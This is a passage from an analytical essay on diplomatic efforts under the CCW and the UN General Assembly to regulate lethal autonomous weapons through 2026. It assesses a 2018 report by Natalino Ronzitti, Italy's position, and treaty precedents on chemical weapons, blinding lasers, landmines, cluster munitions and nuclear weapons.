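Ronzitti wrote that the GGE's discussions "could last years" or end and lead to a negotiation, but he did not say which he thought more likely. The discussions were still going on in November 2026.

In 2019 the GGE adopted eleven guiding principles, which do not bind states. Under them, humans must remain responsible for decisions to use these weapons, because accountability cannot pass to a machine. States should review new weapons, assess the risk of accidents and keep the technology from terrorists. Several principles repeat conclusions from 2017, including those on humanitarian law, civilian research and the CCW as the proper forum, so Ronzitti's verdict on the first session also applies to much of this list. The principles do not specify which weapons a state must give up or how much control a person must have.

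Many governments then came to favour the two-tier approach. It would ban systems that cannot comply with humanitarian law and regulate the others, as Italy's mission in Geneva explains in a note on *Ambassador Leonardo Bencini's statement*. A weapon whose effects nobody could foresee might fall under the ban, while a ship's anti-missile gun would remain lawful within limits. The approach lets a state support a treaty without giving up equipment it already has. But using a weapon in breach of humanitarian law is already illegal, so the ban adds little unless governments agree which weapons it covers, and they had not done so.

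The GGE's mandate also changed. In December 2021, the CCW states asked it to "elaborate, by consensus, possible measures" (UN, 2022). In 2023 they gave it until the end of 2026 to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". The Dutch mission, in *IC LAWS UNGA Resolution 79/62*, calls this a carefully crafted formula. It left open whether the elements were for a treaty or a declaration, so states that wanted a treaty and states that wanted at most a declaration could accept it.

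The resulting draft is known as the rolling text because the chair revised it from session to session. The December 2025 version, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), describes a lethal autonomous weapon as a combination of weapons and other technology that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without human intervention. This is close to the Red Cross definition that Ronzitti had reproduced. The definition was provisional, since the group treated nothing as agreed until everything was. Le Poidevin reports in *Progress on rules for lethal autonomous weapons urgently needed* that the text required "context appropriate human judgment and control". The phrase is a compromise between "judgment", the Pentagon's word, and "control", the word most other governments had used, and it doesn't specify how much of either a person must exercise.

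The last two sessions under the mandate ran from 2 to 6 March and from 31 August to 4 September 2026. In March the chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, told Le Poidevin that technology would overtake the talks if states waited. Russia and the United States still opposed binding rules, by then arguing that existing law was sufficient. On 4 September the GGE adopted its final report by consensus. According to a UN (2026) transcript, the chair of a later preparatory meeting praised the group for agreeing on a set of elements. Campaigners were less impressed. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, calls the report heavily watered down.

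### The review conference of November 2026

The CCW's Seventh Review Conference, held in Geneva from 16 to 20 November, had to decide what to do with the elements. On 22 October, 50 states led by Ireland had asked it for a strict mandate to negotiate. They proposed 25 days of negotiation in 2027 and a draft protocol by the end of that year, according to Bot Mutiny's *Russia and US Seek to Block Binding Rules on Autonomous Weapons* (2026), which relays a report in the Guardian. The 50 included Italy, France and Germany but not the United Kingdom. Halfway through the conference, the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots published a news release titled *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*.

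A majority was not enough, because the CCW decides by consensus. Løvold, who works for a group that campaigns for a treaty, describes how the text was weakened. Most states backed a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. By Thursday evening its main parts were all in square brackets, which mark disputed text, with "consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate". On Friday somebody proposed a "framework protocol", which few delegates understood. After midnight this became an instrument with binding and non-binding elements. At about two in the morning the draft still contained "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both, and by half past three both had been removed.

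The 128 states finally agreed to "elaborate" an instrument over the next two years. The conference president, Julien Thoni, confirmed that some countries had objected to the word "negotiate", according to The New Indian Express' *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026). He expected the process to establish which weapons humanitarian law forbids and which ones states can regulate, as in the two-tier approach. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the result a "significant achievement" but conceded that one could see the glass as half empty, ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reported. The UN Secretary-General had wanted a binding agreement by the end of 2026.

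The change of verb may matter less than the campaigners fear. In 2019 Russia itself sponsored a UN resolution creating a committee to "elaborate" a convention on cybercrime, and the General Assembly adopted the resulting treaty in 2024. Losing "protocol" and "prohibitions and restrictions" is more serious, because the cybercrime committee knew it was writing a treaty, while the CCW states have not agreed whether their instrument will be legally binding. Russia or the United States can also block a binding instrument in 2028.

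Ronzitti was right that the talks might last for years, but he partly misjudged what would hold them up. He called the missing definition the first obstacle. By 2025 the GGE had a provisional description that most governments could work with, but negotiations had still not begun. Two of the leading military powers did not want binding rules, and a better definition would probably not have changed their minds.

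Other governments changed their positions considerably. France and Germany considered legal rules premature in 2017 but joined the call to negotiate in 2026. Belgium, which had proposed the narrowest definition, and six other states (Austria, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama) formally proposed negotiations before the conference.

### What Italy proposes now

Italy now wants a treaty. In a speech summarised in the Italian mission's *Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Ambassador Bencini told the GGE that the instrument "should eventually be an Additional Protocol" to the CCW. Italy wants it to follow the two-tier approach, preserve "sufficient human control" and ensure accountability. *Italy's Participation in the Second 2025 Session* (2025), by Italy's delegation to the Conference on Disarmament, reports that Italy and several other states filed a working paper on the human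 element in 2025. The delegation says that Italy has been actively engaged in the debate since 2013, which is hard to reconcile with Ronzitti's description of 2017.

Italy has answered his complaints about the missing paper and the vague position, though nothing indicates that his report was the reason. A negotiating position is narrower than the doctrine he asked for, and the armed forces and Italian companies cannot learn from it what "sufficient" control means for a weapon they are designing. It is also much weaker than the motion he wanted Parliament to build on, which, as he describes it, would have banned the development and sale of autonomous weapons in Italy. The government proposes to ban only those that cannot comply with humanitarian law.

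## Which kind of treaty, and where to negotiate it

In the 2018 report, Ronzitti starts with the methods states have already used to control weapons, because existing conventions serve as models in the debate on autonomous weapons. States can apply the general principles of the laws of war without adding a new rule. They can ban the use of a weapon but let armies keep it, or also ban making and possessing it. Ronzitti adds that they do this either by treaty, parts of which may become customary law, or by declarations without legal force.

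States have tried both kinds of ban on chemical weapons. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 forbids using them in war but not making or storing them, and several powers kept large stocks for decades in case an enemy used gas first. The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 also bans developing, producing and stockpiling them, and inspectors check that its members comply. Such inspections would be difficult for autonomous weapons, because a drone that fires only on a pilot's command may differ from one that fires by itself only in its software, which an army could change after the inspectors had left. Ronzitti does not discuss verification, but this difficulty is a good reason to consider banning use alone.

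### Nuclear weapons without a definition, and lasers with one

Ronzitti points out that the Non-Proliferation Treaty never defines a nuclear weapon, which shows that a definition is not strictly necessary. But the treaty's negotiators hardly needed one, because nobody seriously disputed which weapons were nuclear and inspectors could measure uranium and plutonium. By contrast, governments cannot agree on whether the Phalanx gun is autonomous, even though they can all examine it. Ronzitti also writes that the provisional definitions proposed in Geneva have no place in a legal text, so he evidently expected negotiators to write a proper one. They now have a definition to start from, as Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that the text nearly 130 countries agreed on in September 2026 contains one.

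His other precedent is the CCW's 1995 protocol on blinding lasers, which identifies the banned weapon by its purpose. He describes it as covering lasers whose "sole purpose" is to cause permanent blindness, but it covers lasers designed to blind "as their sole combat function or as one of their combat functions", and it forbids states to transfer them as well as to use them. In the same passage he misnumbers it as Protocol V, the protocol on explosive remnants of war, though he numbers both correctly earlier.

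The wrong number is harmless, but copying "sole purpose" into a treaty on autonomous weapons would matter a great deal. A treaty limited to weapons whose sole mode is autonomous would exclude the Patriot, which a crew can also run manually, and any other weapon whose maker added a manual switch. Wording modelled on the real protocol would cover a weapon with autonomy as one of its modes.

Opponents of a ban on autonomous weapons reject the comparison with blinding lasers altogether. Ronzitti reports their argument that the protocol covers only lasers meant to blind permanently and still allows lasers that blind by accident or as a side effect. Armies therefore gave up one use of lasers and kept the rest, such as range-finding and guiding bombs. Autonomy could be useful in almost any weapon, so a ban on it would require them to give up much more.

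The United States had made a similar objection to the laser protocol. In January 1995 its delegate said that the difficulties for legitimate battlefield lasers outweighed "any arguable humanitarian benefits", according to Laser Focus World's *Vienna meeting sets ban on blinding laser weapons*. Nine months later the conference adopted the protocol, worded narrowly enough to protect those other lasers, so careful drafting can overcome an objection of this kind. It helped that the harm was easy to picture. According to ICRC's *New Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons*, the Red Cross was at a disadvantage because the lasers were neither indiscriminate nor lethal, but it had evidence from four expert meetings of the horrific effects on victims and thought the weapons would spread widely. Campaigners against autonomous weapons have no such injury to point to, and armies already depend on some of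 these weapons.

### Ban or regulation, treaty or declaration

Ronzitti calls it an "unresolved" problem whether the instrument should prohibit autonomous weapons entirely, including their construction and development, or regulate their use. The closest he comes to a preference is saying that the laser protocol "could" be the model. That protocol does some of both, since it bans one narrow class of laser and requires armies to take feasible precautions against blinding people with the others. The two-tier approach that many governments later adopted has the same structure, so his suggestion was a good one, even if he did not develop it.

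Ronzitti also does not say whether the text should be binding. He reports that some states wanted a "mere" political declaration, as France and Germany then proposed, while others preferred a protocol. A declaration is quicker because no parliament has to ratify it, and in principle a government that would never accept a treaty might still sign a declaration. In 2023 the United States issued a political declaration on the responsible military use of artificial intelligence. More than fifty states endorsed it, but Russia and China did not, so a non-binding text does not necessarily attract powers that would reject a treaty.

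### How the CCW would make a sixth protocol

The CCW has five protocols, so one on autonomous weapons would be the sixth. In Ronzitti's account of Article 8, a state party may propose a conference with the agreement of at least eighteen parties. The conference of the parties then adopts the protocol, which enters into force six months after twenty states have ratified it.

The first part of this is wrong. Under the article, which East Germany's law gazette, the Gesetzblatt der DDR (1984), printed in English, any party may propose a protocol alone. The depositary, the UN Secretary-General, notifies the other parties and must call a conference if "a majority, that shall not be less than eighteen" of them agree. The minimum of eighteen stopped mattering once the convention had a few dozen parties, and with 128 parties now, a majority is 65. The conference is open to all states, including those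 outside the CCW.

Campaigners counted 98 states in favour of a binding instrument in November 2026. If at least 65 of them are parties to the CCW, as seems likely, they could call a negotiating conference under Article 8 over the objections of Russia and the United States. Concluding a protocol there would be harder, because the article requires the conference to adopt it "in the same manner as this Convention", and states adopted the convention by consensus in 1980, as the Swedish legal database lagen.nu records. Ronzitti writes that the conference should decide by consensus but that this is not a permanent rule. Supporters of a treaty could argue for a vote on that basis, though the wording of Article 8 does little to support that argument.

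A review conference can also consider new protocols itself, a route Ronzitti leaves out of his account of the procedure. The 2016 conference had a committee for this purpose, according to the United Nations. The laser protocol came about this way.

Ronzitti is right about entry into force. States adopted the laser protocol in October 1995, and Hungary became the twentieth to ratify it on 30 January 1998, as Disarmament Diplomacy's *Blinding Laser Weapons Protocol* (1998) reports. It entered into force six months later. But a protocol binds only the states that accept it, and the United States did not join this one until 2009. Ronzitti warns that a protocol with few members, or without the most technologically advanced states, would have little effect. Negotiating inside the CCW makes those states more likely to join but does not oblige them to.

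### The case against a separate conference

Ronzitti advises against leaving the CCW to call a separate conference, as states did for cluster munitions, which scatter many small bombs over a wide area. He fears that technologically advanced states would not ratify the resulting convention. At first glance, the record supports him.

| Treaty | Where states negotiated it | What it bans | Who stayed outside |
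|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical Weapons Convention, 1993 | Conference on Disarmament, by consensus | Development, production, possession and use | A few states, including Egypt, Israel and North Korea |
| Blinding-laser protocol, 1995 | CCW, by consensus | Use and transfer | No major military power |
| Landmine treaty, 1997 | Separate conference | Production, possession, transfer and use | China, India, Russia and the United States |
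| Cluster-munition treaty, 2008 | Separate conference | Production, possession, transfer and use | China, India, Russia and the United States |
| Nuclear ban treaty, 2017 | Conference called by the UN General Assembly, by vote | Production, possession, use and threat of use | All nuclear-armed states |

The comparison is biased toward consensus, however, because it leaves out the treaties that consensus prevented. The Conference on Disarmament has never produced the planned treaty to end the production of plutonium and enriched uranium for bombs. States negotiated the landmine and cluster-munition treaties separately because the CCW had failed to agree on strong rules for either weapon. Human Rights Watch (2024), which helped found Stop Killer Robots, argues that a handful of military powers have used the consensus rule to block every proposal to negotiate on autonomous weapons. Procedural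 decisions also require consensus. Tariq Rauf, a former official of the International Atomic Energy Agency, told Deen (2026), in *UN’s Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End*, that Russia blocked the opening of the November conference over the EU's speaking rights. The states never formally adopted an agenda and spent the week in informal session.

Smaller states can also use consensus against the powerful ones. In November 2011 the United States supported a CCW protocol to regulate cluster munitions, three years after other states had banned them in a separate treaty. The Italian news site Blitz Quotidiano reported that the protocol failed to win enough support. Many campaigners were glad, because they feared that a weaker text would make the weapons respectable again. But the biggest owners might have accepted some limits under the protocol, and neither treaty yet limits their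 cluster munitions. Ronzitti could have used this episode to show that a separate treaty can make later agreement with the major powers harder.

The best reply to Ronzitti is that a treaty can affect states that never join it. The United States has not joined the treaty banning cluster munitions, but in 2016 Textron, the last American maker of them, said it would stop producing them because the political climate had made it hard to get government approval for foreign sales. The United States has not joined the landmine treaty either, but under Presidents Obama and Biden its policy was to limit anti-personnel mines to the defence of South Korea.

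This influence has proved easy to reverse. In July 2023 the United States decided to send cluster munitions to Ukraine, where Russia seemed to have already used them, according to Terzogiornale (2023). In 2024 the United States also sent Ukraine anti-personnel mines, although Ukraine is a party to the landmine treaty. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland have since left that treaty because they fear an attack by Russia, which was never bound by it. Countries that haven't joined a ban seem to respect it while they have little need for the weapon, and some members leave when they expect to face an enemy that uses it. This supports Ronzitti's concern about universality, particularly for a weapon that armies expect to be decisive.

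His argument also depends on his assumption that only a few states will have autonomous weapons. If so, a treaty without those states would restrain almost nobody. But Deen reports that the UN human rights chief, Volker Türk, has warned that these weapons could soon become widely accessible. The more states are able to make them, the more a treaty would achieve, even without Russia and the United States.

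### How he reasoned about nuclear weapons

Four months before the report on autonomous weapons, Ronzitti (2017) discussed the treaty banning nuclear weapons in *Lo stato del disarmo nucleare*. States had made that treaty in much the way he would soon advise against. The General Assembly called a special conference, which adopted the treaty in July 2017 with 122 votes. Italy voted against calling the conference and did not attend. The Netherlands was the only NATO member to attend, and it voted against the treaty.

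Ronzitti places the nuclear ban treaty within a trend towards eliminating nuclear weapons and does not call it inadvisable, but he says that it does not seem to be "a point of arrival". He thinks states might make it truly universal by going "step by step", perhaps in an amended version, and that they must defend the Non-Proliferation Treaty in the meantime. He also describes the risk of insisting that the important states join. The 1996 treaty banning all nuclear tests cannot enter into force until 44 named states ratify it, and several have not. The negotiators of the nuclear ban deliberately avoided that condition and required fifty ratifications from any states.

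He wants universal membership in both cases but is far more patient about nuclear weapons. There are reasonable grounds for the difference. The nuclear ban already existed when he wrote, so advice not to negotiate it would have been useless. Nearly every state also belonged to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which would remain in place if the new ban achieved little. Autonomous weapons have no such earlier treaty, and a separate conference might have drawn governments away from Geneva just as the GGE was starting. But he gives none of these reasons, and a supporter of a separate treaty could fairly quote the nuclear paper against the later one.

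The nuclear ban entered into force in January 2021 with 51 ratifications, according to L'Indipendente's *Da oggi in vigore trattato ONU che vieta le armi nucleari* (2021), and no nuclear-armed state has joined. Italy's position was closer to Ronzitti's advice on autonomous weapons than to his nuclear paper. In a statement on the *Coming into effect of the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons*, its mission in Geneva said effective disarmament requires the full involvement of the countries that have the weapons.

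A comparable essay by Ronzitti on chemical disarmament is hard to find, but the Chemical Weapons Convention is good evidence in favour of his preference. According to a document of the Camera dei deputati, the Conference on Disarmament took many years to negotiate it, but 130 countries signed it immediately, including the United States and Russia, which had the largest stocks of chemical weapons.

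### The General Assembly

The General Assembly offers a way around consensus that Ronzitti does not consider for autonomous weapons. It decides by vote and no state has a veto. It adopted the Arms Trade Treaty this way in 2013, after Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked the text at a conference that required consensus. China abstained but joined the treaty in 2020, so a major power that does not support a treaty at first may later accept it.

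The Assembly has passed a resolution on autonomous weapons every year since 2023. Italy co-sponsored the first, which did not call for negotiations, as Atlas of Wars noted. In December 2024 the Assembly voted 166 to 3, with 15 abstentions, to hold consultations in New York. Russia, Belarus and North Korea voted against, the University of Padova Human Rights Centre reported, and the abstainers included China, India, Israel and Ukraine. Officials from 96 countries attended the consultations in May 2025, according to Human Rights Watch's *UN* (2025).

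That November, the Assembly's disarmament committee asked the CCW to complete the elements of an instrument "with a view to future negotiations". Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* gives the vote as 156 to 5, with 8 abstentions. The United States joined Russia in voting against the resolution. In autumn 2026, support rose to 163 states, according to Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*.

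These majorities are much larger than the 98 states that wanted a binding instrument in Geneva, because a government can vote for more discussion without wanting a treaty. None of the resolutions up to 2025 opened negotiations, and such resolutions do not bind states. Rauf told Deen that the states most committed to binding rules are increasingly prepared to leave the CCW if it remains blocked. He thinks their decision will depend on what the CCW produces in 2027 and 2028 and on whether the majority has the political will to move.
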